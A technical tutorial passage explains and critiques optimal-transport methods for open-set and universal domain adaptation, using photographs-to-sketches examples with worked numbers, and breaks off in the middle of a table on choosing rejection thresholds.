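Suppose the features are single numbers, with source samples at 0 and 1 and target samples at 0.1, 1.1 and 5. The cost is the absolute distance, each source sample has mass ½, and $\eta = 0.5$.

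| | Target at 0.1 | Target at 1.1 | Target at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mass from the source at 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.00005 |
| Share of the mass from the source at 1 | 0.168 | 0.832 | 0.0003 |
| Received mass | 0.524 | 0.475 | 0.0002 |

The target at 5 now receives almost nothing, as it should, but at $\eta = 50$ it would receive 0.316 of the total mass. When $\eta$ is very small, each photograph sends almost all its mass to the nearest sketch. With one source sample at 0 and two targets at 0.1 and 0.2, the second target receives 45% of the mass at $\eta = 0.5$ but only 0.005% at $\eta = 0.01$. A sketch of a cat can then receive as little mass as a sketch of an elephant because another cat sketch is slightly closer to the photograph.

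### The threshold and reverse validation

Kechaou and colleagues reject a target sample if its received mass is at most

$$\lambda = \tau\,\frac{\eta}{n_S+n_T},$$

where $n_S$ is the number of source samples and $\tau$ is a multiplier. (The paper calls it $\alpha$, which here stands for the unseen share.) They chose this form because useful thresholds in their experiments grew with $\eta$ and were of the order of $1/(n_S+n_T)$.

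In the example, $\tau = 1$ gives a threshold of 0.1, and the rule rejects only the target at 5. With $\tau = 10$, the threshold equals the total mass of 1.0, and the rule rejects all three targets. The rule also depends on the units of the features. If the engineer multiplies every position and $\eta$ by 10, the received masses stay the same, but the threshold for $\tau = 1$ rises to 1.0. A value of $\tau$ that works for one set of features may not work for another.

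To choose $\eta$ and $\tau$ without target labels, Kechaou and colleagues use *reverse validation*. They first run the method normally and remove the rejected target samples. They then swap the domains, so that the remaining target samples send mass to the source samples. All the source samples belong to known classes, so few of them should fall below the threshold on the way back. Here is the result for three values of $\tau$ in the example:

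| $\tau$ | Threshold | Targets kept | Source samples rejected on the way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.1, 1.1 and 5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% |

The check shows that $\tau = 5$ rejects too much. But it cannot distinguish $\tau = 1$ from $\tau = 0.0001$, which accepts the unseen sample, because an extra sender does not stop the source samples from receiving mass. The formula in the paper also contradicts the paper's stated aim, since it selects the setting with the *highest* share of source samples at or below the threshold, which here is $\tau = 5$. This is probably an error in the text, but anyone implementing the method should verify it.

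The search selected $\eta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$ for artificial data, and $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 10$ for rejection on images of digits. If the domains have equally many samples, both settings reject samples that receive less than 5% of the average mass.

### Results on digits

The rejection tests use the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with the known classes as the positive class. A detector that accepts every sample has an F1 of 0.75 when 40% of the target is unseen, 0.67 at 50% and 0.57 at 60%, so a moderate score may be little better than rejecting nothing.

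On clusters of artificial points, the method's F1 score was between 0.95 and 1. PISVM, a support vector machine with a rejection rule, scored 0.5 when two thirds of the target samples were unseen, the same as accepting every sample. For images, Kechaou and colleagues trained a network on source digits and computed the couplings from its features. When source and target both came from MNIST, the method scored between 0.93 and 0.99 over five choices of known and unseen digits. From MNIST to USPS, it scored between 0.74 and 0.92. The lowest score was on a task with 50% unseen samples, where WSVM, another support vector machine, scored 0.79.

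The full method adds a second transport problem to label the samples that remain. It fixes the target masses and lets the proportions of the source classes vary, which corrects for label shift. Each sketch then gets the label of the class that sends it the most mass. The F1-scores for both steps together, over the same five choices of digits, were as follows:

| Source → target | Mean F1 | Range |
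|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST | 0.94 | 0.91–0.97 |
| SVHN → SVHN | 0.88 | 0.82–0.91 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.74 | 0.65–0.82 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 0.65 | 0.53–0.74 |
| USPS → MNIST | 0.61 | 0.52–0.74 |

The scores fall sharply when the digits look different in the two domains. Rejection seems to be the main problem for USPS → MNIST, because the labelling step scored 0.92 in a separate test without unseen classes. For SVHN → MNIST, the labelling step alone scored only 0.65. The network's features came from source training and were never adapted, so these results are better evidence of how transport performs on such features than of the best it can achieve.

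### Penalties on unequal masses

Unbalanced transport lies between fixed and free masses. Its penalty for departures from the planned mass $b_j$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\kappa\sum_j\left(r_j\log\frac{r_j}{b_j} - r_j + b_j\right).$$

With $\kappa = 0$ the target masses are free, and as $\kappa$ grows the coupling approaches the balanced one. Adding this penalty to the example, with planned masses of ⅓ and the source side still fixed, gives these received masses:

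| $\kappa$ | Target at 0.1 | Target at 1.1 | Target at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

*Open-Set Domain Adaptation via Target-Relaxed Optimal Transport* (Ren, Huang and Yan, 2026) also relaxes only the target side, and proves that this can reduce matches between known and unknown classes. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (Ren, Guo and Yan, 2026) turns the received mass $r_j$ into a score, $1/n_T - r_j$. Its method, ReOT, treats a sample as known if the score is below 0, meaning the sample receives more than the average mass, and as unseen if the score is above $1/(2n_T)$, meaning it receives less than half the average. ReOT leaves the samples in between undecided. In the example, the target at 5 counts as unseen for $\kappa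 = 0.5$ but is undecided for $\kappa = 5$, because its mass of 0.19 is just above half the average, 0.17.

ReOT comes with a theorem that the mean score is below 0 for known samples and above 0 for unseen ones, given a suitable regularisation strength and a small enough penalty. The theorem assumes that known samples are closer than unseen ones to the source samples with the same predicted label. It covers only mean scores, so individual cats and elephants can still score on the wrong side of 0.

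ReOT identified 94.5% of the unseen samples on Office, 90.7% on ImageCLEF and 79.5% on Office-Home. Its H-scores were 93.4, 84.4 and 70.3, and the best competing methods scored 93.3, 81.4 and 70.7, so ReOT has a clear advantage only on ImageCLEF. ReOT also blocks transport between source samples and target samples whose predicted labels differ from the source labels, so these results do not show how much scoring by received mass contributes on its own.

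*Distinguish Then Exploit* (Liu, Dan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score when the source data are no longer available, for example because of privacy restrictions. It estimates a mass for each target sample with partially unbalanced transport, then quantises these masses to separate known from unseen samples. For the toy shop, this would suit a supplier that is allowed to share its classifier but not its catalogue photographs.

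### Transport to class prototypes

*Unified Optimal Transport Framework for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Chang, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the source samples with one *prototype* per class, a learned vector that represents the class. Its method, UniOT, is for universal adaptation and therefore penalises unequal masses on both sides.

For a batch of $B$ target samples and $k$ source classes, UniOT computes the cosine similarity between each sample and each class prototype. It then finds the unbalanced coupling that favours similar pairs, with planned masses of $1/B$ per sample and initially $1/k$ per prototype. After dividing the coupling by its total mass, UniOT checks that the largest entry in a sample's row is at least $1/B$ and that the corresponding prototype has a total mass of at least $1/k$. A sample that passes both tests gets that prototype's class as a pseudo-label for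 training.

Suppose a batch of four sketches has this coupling:

| Sketch | Cat | Dog | Horse | Received mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dog | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Ambiguous cat | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Elephant | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The thresholds are 0.25 for the samples and 0.33 for the prototypes. The clear cat and the dog pass both tests. The elephant fails because its largest entry is 0.06. The ambiguous cat receives more than the average mass, but it also fails because that mass comes from several classes. UniOT's score therefore combines received mass with a form of confidence.

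The second test can exclude good samples. If only one sketch in a large batch showed a horse, the horse prototype could easily have less than a third of the mass, and the sketch would get no pseudo-label however well it matched the prototype. At test time, UniOT uses only the first test, on the whole target set at once.

A more basic problem with the first test is that, in practice, it rejects at least one sample from every batch, even if there are no unseen classes. The whole coupling sums to 1, so all $B$ samples can reach $1/B$ only if each receives exactly that much mass, all from a single class. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may misclassify known samples when few samples come from unseen classes, and they address this with *adaptive filling*.

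UniOT first roughly divides the samples into those with a similarity above 0.7 and the rest. If either group makes up more than half, it adds features to the smaller group until the two are equal in size. To add likely unseen samples, it averages target features with their farthest source prototypes. To add likely known samples, it reuses features that passed the tests without filling. Suppose four known sketches each receive between 0.23 and 0.26 of the mass, so some fall below the threshold of 0.25. If UniOT adds four artificial negatives that receive 0.01 each, the known sketches still share 0.96, but the threshold drops to 0.125 and all of them pass.

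The detection uses a predefined threshold of 0.7, the same for every dataset, although Chang and colleagues describe it as free of predefined thresholds. They store earlier target features in a memory queue and add them to each batch of 36 samples, because averages over so few samples are unreliable.

UniOT had the highest average H-score of the methods in the paper on all four benchmarks. It scored 91.1 on Office, 76.6 on Office-Home, 57.3 on VisDA and 52.0 on DomainNet, against 85.4, 74.7, 55.3 and 49.2 for the strongest competitors. In a test on one pair of Office domains with varying numbers of private classes, it also stayed ahead of three earlier methods. The transport score is only part of the reason, because UniOT also trains the network to cluster the target samples:

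| Training | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.1 | 76.6 |
| Without adaptive filling | 89.9 | 72.7 |
| Without pseudo-labels for known classes | 79.7 | 75.6 |
| Without clustering | 83.6 | 69.7 |

The pseudo-labels from the coupling add 11 points on Office but only one on Office-Home, where clustering matters much more. On Office-Home, the method scores lower without adaptive filling than without any pseudo-labels for known classes. Wrong pseudo-labels may be the cause, though the ablation does not show this directly.

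### Transporting part of the mass

Partial transport keeps limits on the masses but moves only a total of $s$:

$$\sum_j P_{ij} \le a_i, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} \le b_j, \qquad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij} = s.$$

If each target in the one-dimensional example can receive at most ⅓, then transporting a total mass of $s = ⅔$ is ideal without entropic regularisation. The targets at 0.1 and 1.1 are filled and the target at 5 receives nothing. With $s = 0.9$, the remaining 0.233 must go to the target at 5. With $s = 0.5$, the two known targets together receive 0.167 too little. The right $s$ is the share of the target that belongs to known classes, $1-\alpha$, which the engineer does not know. *Partial Distribution Alignment via Adaptive Optimal Transport* (2025) objects to fixing the mass in advance for this reason. In *Prototypical Partial Optimal Transport for Universal Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Gu and Sun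 (2024) still consider partial alignment the natural formulation when either domain may have private classes.

Xu and colleagues avoid choosing $s$. Their method, JPOT, takes 128 samples from each domain, pairs them one to one with balanced transport, and computes the mean cost of the pairs. It then cuts every pair whose cost is above the mean and treats the target samples in those pairs as unseen. During training, JPOT pulls the remaining pairs together, pushes the cut pairs apart, and uses the cut samples to estimate the mean and spread of the unseen class.

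The mean adapts to the data, but using it as the threshold can still misclassify samples. For four sketches with pair costs of 1, 2, 2 and 7, the mean is 3, and JPOT flags only the last. If the batch has no elephants and the costs are 1, 2, 2 and 3, JPOT still flags one sketch. If all four sketches show elephants and have costs of 7, 7, 8 and 10, it accepts three of them. The one-to-one pairing causes further errors. If a batch has three cat sketches but only two cat photographs, one sketch has to be paired with a photograph of another animal.

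JPOT nevertheless did well on digits in 2020. On SVHN → MNIST, its accuracy was 86.7% on unseen digits and 75.3% on known digits, compared with 9.2% and 71.6% for DeepJDOT. Averaged over three tasks, it recognised 94.0% of the unseen digits, compared with 88.1% for STA, the strongest competitor. STA was slightly better on known digits, at 87.2% against 85.4%. Much of JPOT's success may come from training, since on MNIST → USPS the full method reached 96.9% on unseen digits, while a simpler version that only pulled the kept pairs together reached 87.4%.

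### Received mass depends on the other samples

All these scores compare a target sample with the rest of the target set. With free target masses, the softmax runs over target samples instead of classes. Adding the same constant to every cost doesn't change its output, as with the logits in an ordinary softmax. In the example, adding 3 to every distance would leave the received masses at 0.524, 0.475 and 0.0002.

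This can be an advantage. If pencil lines add the same distance between every sketch and the photographs, that distance cancels out, and only the differences between sketches matter. A fixed limit on distance would reject all the sketches, including the cats. But the same cancellation makes the score misleading when the batch has few or no known samples. Suppose a batch contains only two elephants, at 5 and 6. All the mass from the photographs must go to these two, so the elephant at 5 receives 0.881, compared with 0.0002 in the earlier batch, and the one at 6 receives 0.119. With $\tau = 1$, the threshold is 0.125, so the method accepts the elephant at 5.

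Duplicates also change the score. If a customer uploads the sketch at 0.1 twice, the received mass of each copy falls from 0.524 to 0.306, because the copies compete for the same photographs. Label shift has this effect on whole classes. Suppose that all mass stays within the correct class and spreads evenly over its samples. A class that makes up a share $p_S$ of the source and $p_T$ of the whole target then has

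$$r_j = \frac{1}{n_T}\cdot\frac{p_S}{p_T}$$

for each of its target samples. If cats make up 20% of the photographs and 50% of the sketches, each sketched cat receives only 40% of the average mass. ReOT's cut at half the average would flag them all, even though every cat photograph went to a cat sketch. Kechaou and colleagues' 5% limit is safer here, since it would take a twentyfold difference in shares to cause the same error. Their correction for label shift comes too late to help, because it follows the rejection step.

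The share of unseen samples, $\alpha$, also affects the result. If the known classes keep their relative proportions and no mass goes to elephants, each known sketch receives $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the average. When half the sketches show elephants, this is twice the average, which leaves a wide margin. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it is only 1.01 times the average, so small differences between known sketches can put many of them below the average. About 70% of random batches of 36 would also contain no elephants, and a rule that always flags something would flag only known samples in those batches.

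Ren, Guo and Yan tested ReOT on an Office-Home task with 25 shared classes after removing all the unseen classes. They report that it rarely flagged known samples as unseen and classified about 82% of the target samples correctly. This suggests that a wide margin below the average can prevent many false alarms, but they tested only one task, and ReOT had also trained the features to form compact classes.

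Larger sets make the averages more stable, and if the engineer scores the whole target at once, the scores no longer depend on how it is divided into batches. If that takes too much computation, the engineer can score each sketch in several random batches and inspect those whose result changes. Neither step removes the effect of label shift or of the share of target samples that come from unseen classes.

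Penalties on both sides can preserve some information about absolute cost, because the total mass is not fixed. For one photograph and one sketch, each with planned mass 1 and no entropic regularisation, the optimal mass is $\exp(-C/(2\kappa))$. With a penalty weight of $\kappa = 0.5$, that is 0.90 for a cost of 0.1 and 0.02 for a cost of 4, so a lone elephant at the higher cost would receive very little mass. UniOT loses this information when it divides the coupling by its total mass. Keeping the information would help with a batch of elephants, but a cat in an unusual drawing style would also receive less mass.

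## Use the classifier's predictions inside the transport problem

A feature distance mixes drawing style with class, so a coupling based on it can send too little mass to an oddly drawn cat. If the classifier still recognises the cat, its prediction can make the correct match cheaper. *Joint Distribution Optimal Transportation for Domain Adaptation* (2017) proposed a transport cost that combines both kinds of information, and Damodaran, Kellenberger and colleagues (2018), in *DeepJDOT*, applied it to the features of a neural network. In the version that Mussard and colleagues use, matching photograph $i$ with sketch $j$ costs

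$$C_{ij} = \mu\,\lVert g(x_i)-g(x_j)\rVert^2 + \lVert y_i - h(x_j)\rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ gives the features, $h$ gives the predicted probabilities, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the feature distance. The label $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the photograph's class and 0 elsewhere. (The original DeepJDOT uses cross-entropy for the second term.)

On each batch, DeepJDOT first holds the network fixed and finds the balanced coupling with the lowest transport cost. It then holds the coupling fixed and updates the network to reduce both this cost and the usual classification loss on the source. This update pulls matched features together and trains the classifier to give each sketch the labels of the photographs matched to it.

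This works well when both domains have the same classes. MNIST-M puts the MNIST digits on patches of colour photographs. DeepJDOT raised accuracy from 60.8% without adaptation to 92.4% when adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M. Without the label term, its accuracy was 82.3%.

### Why overconfidence makes a false match cheaper

The 2017 method assumes that some transformation turns the source's joint distribution of inputs and labels into the target's. No such transformation exists if the target contains elephants, because "elephant" is not among the source labels. The cost can only compare the elephant with the known classes, using a prediction that must be wrong.

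With the classes in the order horse, cat, dog, the label costs are as follows:

| Prediction for the sketch | Label cost to a horse photograph | Label cost to a cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.0006 | 1.94 |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.667 | 0.667 |

If the first sketch shows an elephant, the classifier's overconfidence makes the cost of matching it with a horse almost zero. For a badly drawn horse to which the classifier gives equal probabilities for every class, the correct match has a cost of 0.667. Cross-entropy has the same problem, with a cost of 0.02 for the elephant and 1.10 for the badly drawn horse.

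The label term can even change which of the two sketches receives more mass. Suppose the squared feature distance from a horse photograph is 1.0 to the elephant and 0.5 to the badly drawn horse. With free target masses and $\eta = 0.5$, the elephant receives 27% of the photograph's mass if the cost includes only features. Adding the label term with $\mu = 1$ raises the cost to 1.0006 for the elephant and 1.167 for the badly drawn horse, and the elephant then receives 58%.

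Training on this coupling then moves the elephant's features towards those of the horses. The label cost of 0.0006 is so low that it barely changes the elephant's prediction.

### UniJDOT: separate the batch before matching

UniJDOT, a method by Mussard and colleagues, is meant to remove samples that likely come from unseen classes before it can match them to source samples. It was designed for universal domain adaptation on time series, but the steps would be the same for sketches.

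The method starts with a network trained on the source and uses the distance-weighted confidence described earlier, which multiplies the logits by a softmax of the negative distances to the classes. It computes these distances using a memory of source samples from every class, so a class missing from the current batch still has a nearest neighbour.

When a sketch is equally far from all $k$ classes, the weighting divides every logit by $k$, just like temperature scaling with $T=k$. In other cases, the new confidence also depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary confidence ignores. For example, sketches with logits (4, 1, 0) and (0, −3, −4) have the same ordinary confidence, but if both are at distances (1, 3, 3) from the three classes, their new confidences are 0.92 and 0.42. This dependence helps only if elephants tend to have lower logits.

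UniJDOT then splits each batch with an automatic threshold on these confidences. It treats samples above the threshold as coming from classes common to both domains and the rest as coming from unseen classes. This assumes that every batch contains both kinds.

The flagged samples need something to match, so UniJDOT creates *anchors*. For features, it runs k-means on all the target samples to get several starting centres, and updates them during training with a moving average based on the flagged samples. Several centres allow for more than one unseen class. For predictions, there is a single anchor, $r = (1/k,\dots,1/k)$, the least confident prediction possible. The cost of matching anchor $a$ with a flagged sample is

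$$\mu\,\lVert a-g(x_j)\rVert^2 + \lVert r-h(x_j)\rVert^2.$$

The full cost matrix has four blocks:

$$\bar C = \begin{pmatrix} C^{\text{common}} & \xi \\ \xi & C^{\text{unseen}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top rows are for photographs and the bottom rows for anchors. The left columns are for accepted sketches and the right columns for flagged ones. The constant $\xi$ is at least as large as any cost in the other two blocks, which discourages matches between photographs and flagged sketches.

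Suppose the elephant with the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is at a squared distance of 0.5 from the nearest anchor. With $\mu = 1$, the cost of that match is $0.5 + 0.627 = 1.127$. This is higher than the 1.0006 for the horse photograph in DeepJDOT, but UniJDOT replaces that lower cost with $\xi$. Training can now reduce the cost by making the elephant's prediction more even. If the split wrongly accepts the elephant, though, the cost is essentially the same as in DeepJDOT, and the elephant can again be matched to the horse photograph at the lower cost.

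UniJDOT uses unbalanced transport, partly because the number of flagged samples varies. With 32 photographs and 8 anchors of equal mass, the anchors hold 20% of the source mass. If the split flags half the sketches, those sketches hold 50% of the target mass. A balanced coupling would then have to send at least 30% of the total mass from photographs to flagged sketches at cost $\xi$. An unbalanced coupling can leave some of that mass unsent.

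*Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) also trains the model to spread its predictions evenly across classes for uncertain samples, but without transport. It separates samples by gradient norms and gives those likely to be from known classes pseudo-labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

### What the UniJDOT experiments test

The experiments use movement data from phone sensors (HAR and HHAR) and brain recordings of sleep stages (Sleep-EDF). Each person is a domain, and in each pair of people, each domain has one class that the other lacks. The original paper tuned every method on HAR and reused the settings on the other datasets. Mussard, Pacheco and colleagues later tuned the methods separately for each dataset in *Universal Domain Adaptation Benchmark for Time Series Data Representation* (2025). The table gives mean H-scores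 over ten pairs, using each method's best network in the benchmark.

| | HAR | HHAR | Sleep-EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniJDOT, tuned on HAR | 62 | 53 | 51 |
| Best other method, tuned on HAR | 60 (UAN) | 46 (UAN) | 44 (UniOT) |
| UniJDOT, tuned on each dataset | 64.6 | 61.2 | 55.6 |
| Best other method, tuned on each dataset | 62.3 (UAN) | 54.3 (UniOT) | 57.6 (UAN) |

UniJDOT does well in both comparisons, but part of its original advantage came from the reused settings. PPOT, the prototypical partial transport method of Yang, Gu and Sun, scored 3 on HHAR in the first paper and 48.6 in the benchmark. UniJDOT's results also depend on the network. With a plain convolutional network on Sleep-EDF, it scored 44.3, behind four of the other five methods.

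An ablation in the original paper removed parts of the detector and a layer that extracts frequency features:

| Version | HAR | HHAR | Sleep-EDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62 | 53 | 51 |
| Without distance weighting | 53 | 40 | 45 |
| With a fixed threshold | 61 | 41 | 49 |
| Without distance weighting, with a fixed threshold | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Without the frequency layer | 52 | 59 | 47 |

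Distance weighting adds 6 to 13 points, which supports checking the classifier's confidence against the features. The collapse in the fourth row is harder to interpret because Mussard and colleagues chose the fixed thresholds from test results for the full method, whose confidences are distance-weighted. Unweighted confidences are usually higher, so the same threshold may have accepted nearly every sample.

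The ablation gives good evidence for the detector, but it does not show how much the new transport problem contributes, because no version removes the anchors or goes back to the DeepJDOT cost matrix.

### Masked transport

A stricter way to use predictions is to forbid matches between different labels. Luo and Ren (2023), in *MOT*, introduced this *masked transport* for partial adaptation, where the target lacks some source classes. It multiplies the cost of each pair by

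$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i = \hat y_j \\ \infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the pseudo-label of target sample $j$. A photograph of a horse can then send mass only to sketches that the classifier labels as horses. Luo and Ren proved that masked transport is equivalent to transport within each class, but their theorem assumes that every target class also occurs in the source. Elephants violate that assumption.

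ReOT, the method of Ren, Guo and Yan, adapts masked transport to the open-set case and computes its score, $s_j = 1/n_T - r_j$, from the masked coupling. The photographs send a total mass of 1, so the $n_T$ sketches receive $1/n_T$ each on average, and the scores always average zero.

This example has four sketches, free target masses and $\eta = 1$. Cats make up 60% of the photographs and horses 40%. The cost is the same for every photograph of the matching class.

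| Sketch | Pseudo-label | Cost | Received mass | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 5 | 0.300 | −0.050 |
| Another cat | cat | 5 | 0.300 | −0.050 |
| Horse | horse | 1 | 0.352 | −0.102 |
| Elephant | horse | 3 | 0.048 | 0.202 |

No single limit on distance could accept both cats and reject the elephant, because the cats are further from the cat photographs than the elephant is from the horse photographs. With the mask, the elephant competes only with the sketched horse, which is closer to the horse photographs than the elephant is. The mask therefore handles the case where drawing changes cats much more than it changes horses.

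Ren, Guo and Yan justify the cut-off of $1/(2n_T)$ for unseen samples by likening the received mass $r_j$ to a probability that the sample is known. They require the score, $1/n_T - r_j$, to exceed $r_j$, which gives $r_j < 1/(2n_T)$, or less than half the average mass. The cut-off here is 0.125, and the elephant receives less than that, so ReOT flags it as unseen.

The comparison with a probability is loose, however, because the horse receives 1.41 times the average mass and a probability cannot exceed 1. The cut-off is best seen as a safety margin, which ReOT needs because the scores average zero even if there are no elephants.

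### The local-distance condition

The theorem that separates the mean scores of known and unseen samples depends on a condition within each pseudo-label. For every source sample $z$ of class $k$, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{c(z,z')}\,\big|\,z' \text{ known},\ \hat y'=k\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[e^{c(z,z')}\,\big|\,z' \text{ unseen},\ \hat y'=k\big],$$

where $c$ is the transport cost, normally the squared feature distance. "Known" here means any known class, so a cat that the classifier mistakes for a horse counts on the left-hand side for horses.

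One such mistake can break the condition, because the exponential gives large costs so much weight. Suppose two sketched horses are at cost 1 from the horse photographs, a cat mislabelled as a horse is at cost 4, and an elephant with the same pseudo-label is at cost 2.5. The three sketches from known classes have a lower average cost than the elephant, 2.0 compared with 2.5, but their average $e^c$ is higher, 20.0 compared with 12.2, so the theorem no longer applies. The condition also depends on the scale of the features. If all the costs were ten times smaller, the averages of $e^c$ would be 1.23 for the known classes and 1.28 for the elephant, and the condition would hold.

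### How ReOT trains, and what its results show

ReOT trains the classifier on the labelled photographs and on the flagged sketches, which it labels "unknown". A transport loss pulls accepted sketches towards their matched photographs and pushes flagged ones away. A reconstruction loss replaces each photograph's features with the average features of the sketches it sends mass to, weighted by that mass, and trains the classifier to give this average the photograph's label.

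The table shows how the losses affect the H-score in the open-set setting:

| Losses | ImageCLEF | Office | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 80.9 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| With the transport loss | 83.2 | 91.1 | 65.8 |
| With the reconstruction loss | 82.1 | 90.6 | 66.4 |
| All three | 84.4 | 93.4 | 70.3 |

Both additional losses help on every dataset. But the classification loss, as defined, already includes the sketches flagged by the mass they receive, so the first row is not a baseline without transport. The paper also does not compare masked with unmasked transport. It tests a different transport cost, based on how easily a domain discriminator confuses the two samples. This change lowered the H-score by about 1.7 points on one Office task.

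ReOT's results on ImageCLEF suggest that rejection can stay high even when the pseudo-labels are poor. On the three tasks with images from the Bing search engine as the target, it recognised only 55% to 58% of the known samples but rejected 81% to 90% of the unseen ones. Some of the known samples it failed to recognise may also have been rejected.

A less strict option is a soft mask. Zhai, Ren and Yan (2025), in *Soft-Masked Semi-Dual Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation*, object that hard pseudo-labels "may be error-prone" and instead multiply the cost by

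$$S_{ij} = \frac{\exp(1-h(x_i)^{\top}h(x_j))}{\sum_l \exp(1-h(x_i)^{\top}h(x_l))}.$$

For a given photograph, the weights of any two sketches differ by at most a factor of $e \approx 2.72$, so a wrong prediction raises the weight of the correct match without ruling it out. The elephant sketch with a predicted probability of 0.98 for horse still gets an advantage, because its weight is about half that of a sketch with an even prediction. In an ablation on partial adaptation, removing the soft mask lowered accuracy, but Zhai and colleagues did not compare the soft mask with a hard one.

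### Does the loop correct errors or amplify them?

All the methods that train on such a coupling have a feedback loop. The predictions affect the coupling, the coupling determines which samples are matched or get pseudo-labels, and training on those samples changes the predictions. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes a similar loop in object detection, where a confident false detection becomes a pseudo-label and the next round of training makes the detector more confident in it.

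ReOT can correct a wrong pseudo-label if better-matching samples compete for the same mass. The elephant in the example was first pseudo-labeled "horse", but a real horse received most of the mass, so the classifier will be trained to label the elephant "unknown".

Now suppose the classifier labels the elephant a dog, no other sketch has that label, and dogs make up 30% of the photographs. All the dog photographs must send their mass to the elephant, however far away it is. It receives 0.3, more than the average of 0.25, so ReOT classifies it as a known sample, and training then pulls it towards the dogs.

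Known samples can also stay wrongly flagged as unknown. If the classifier mistakes a sketched cat for a dog, closer sketches of real dogs may receive nearly all the mass, and ReOT flags the cat. Once the classifier learns to label the cat "unknown", the mask blocks all its matches, because no photograph has that label. The cat then receives zero mass and its score is $1/n_T$, so ReOT flags it again in every later round unless training on other images changes its prediction.

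UniJDOT has no such permanent block, since it splits every batch afresh. But its training also tends to reinforce the previous split. If it flags a horse, the loss makes the horse's prediction more even and pulls its features towards the anchors, so the horse is more likely to be flagged again. If it accepts an elephant, the loss pulls the elephant towards the photographs. Training on correctly sorted samples can still help, because the same network processes all the samples.

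The closed-set experiments with DeepJDOT suggest that the loop can correct more errors than it creates. Damodaran and colleagues tested a version without the classification loss on the source, so the classifier learned only from labels passed through the coupling. From USPS to MNIST, this version reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for a classifier trained only on the source and 96.4% for the full method. From MNIST to MNIST-M, the corresponding figures were 73.6%, 60.8% and 92.4%. They suggest that the version without source loss may overfit to noisy labels from the coupling. Training on correct source labels as well appears to limit the harm from these noisy labels, though not for every class. On VisDA with all classes shared, DeepJDOT raised mean accuracy from 28.0% to 66.9% but lowered accuracy on cars from 94.7% to 87.3%.

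The evidence is less favourable when some classes are unseen. Xu and colleagues compared DeepJDOT with an open-set support vector machine without adaptation. The table gives accuracy on known digits first, then on unseen digits.

| Task | Support vector machine | DeepJDOT |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST | 63.1 / 10.5 | 71.6 / 9.2 |
| USPS → MNIST | 32.3 / 97.5 | 89.4 / 66.7 |
| MNIST → USPS | 77.9 / 89.0 | 85.8 / 74.4 |

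DeepJDOT recognised more known digits and rejected fewer unseen ones on all three tasks. Absorption of the unseen classes could explain this, but so could the different ways the two methods reject samples, or balanced transport, which forces matches for unseen digits even if the predictions are not overconfident. The comparison cannot separate these causes.

For ReOT, the classifier's final rejection rate is close to the share of unseen samples that the transport score identifies (96.6% and 94.5% on Office, 90.9% and 90.7% on ImageCLEF). We would expect this if the classifier mostly learns to reproduce the coupling's labels, whether they are right or wrong. More encouragingly, false rejections did not build up during training in Ren, Guo and Yan's Office-Home test. That test had no unseen classes, so it could not show what happens to unseen samples that are wrongly accepted.

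UniJDOT's results vary a lot between runs. On one HAR task, its H-score was 44 ± 33 over ten random starts, while UAN scored 80 ± 4. The paper calls the ± values standard errors, but ten scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard error above 17, so they are probably standard deviations. The variation could come from a loop that reinforces its first split or from unstable training.

None of these experiments deliberately corrupts the pseudo-labels and tracks the errors during training. The engineer could do this with photographs altered to look like sketches, treating horses as the unseen class. They would change 20% of the pseudo-labels at the start, then count the wrong ones after each round of training. Comparing the results with a second run, with a coupling based only on features, would show whether the predictions helped correct the errors or made them persist.

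## Set the rejection threshold without target labels

UniJDOT and ReOT both split the target samples into accepted and flagged ones before training on them, so a badly chosen threshold affects the adapted model as well as the final labels. The engineer has to set the threshold without knowing which sketches show elephants.

### The best cut depends on costs and on the unseen share

Take a score for which higher values mean a more familiar sample. Let $f_K$ and $f_U$ be the densities of this score for known and unseen classes, and $F_K$ and $F_U$ the corresponding cumulative distributions. Rejecting a known sample costs $c_K$, and accepting an unseen one costs $c_U$. If the engineer rejects everything below $t$, the expected cost per sample is

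$$(1-\alpha)\,c_K\,F_K(t) + \alpha\,c_U\,\big(1-F_U(t)\big).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best cut:

$$\frac{f_K(t)}{f_U(t)} = \frac{\alpha\,c_U}{(1-\alpha)\,c_K}.$$

Suppose the scores of known sketches are normally distributed with mean 0.8, and those of elephants with mean 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best threshold is then $0.65 + 0.033\log\frac{\alpha c_U}{(1-\alpha)c_K}$.

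| Unseen share | Cost of a missed elephant, relative to a rejected cat | Best threshold | Known rejected | Elephants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.65 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
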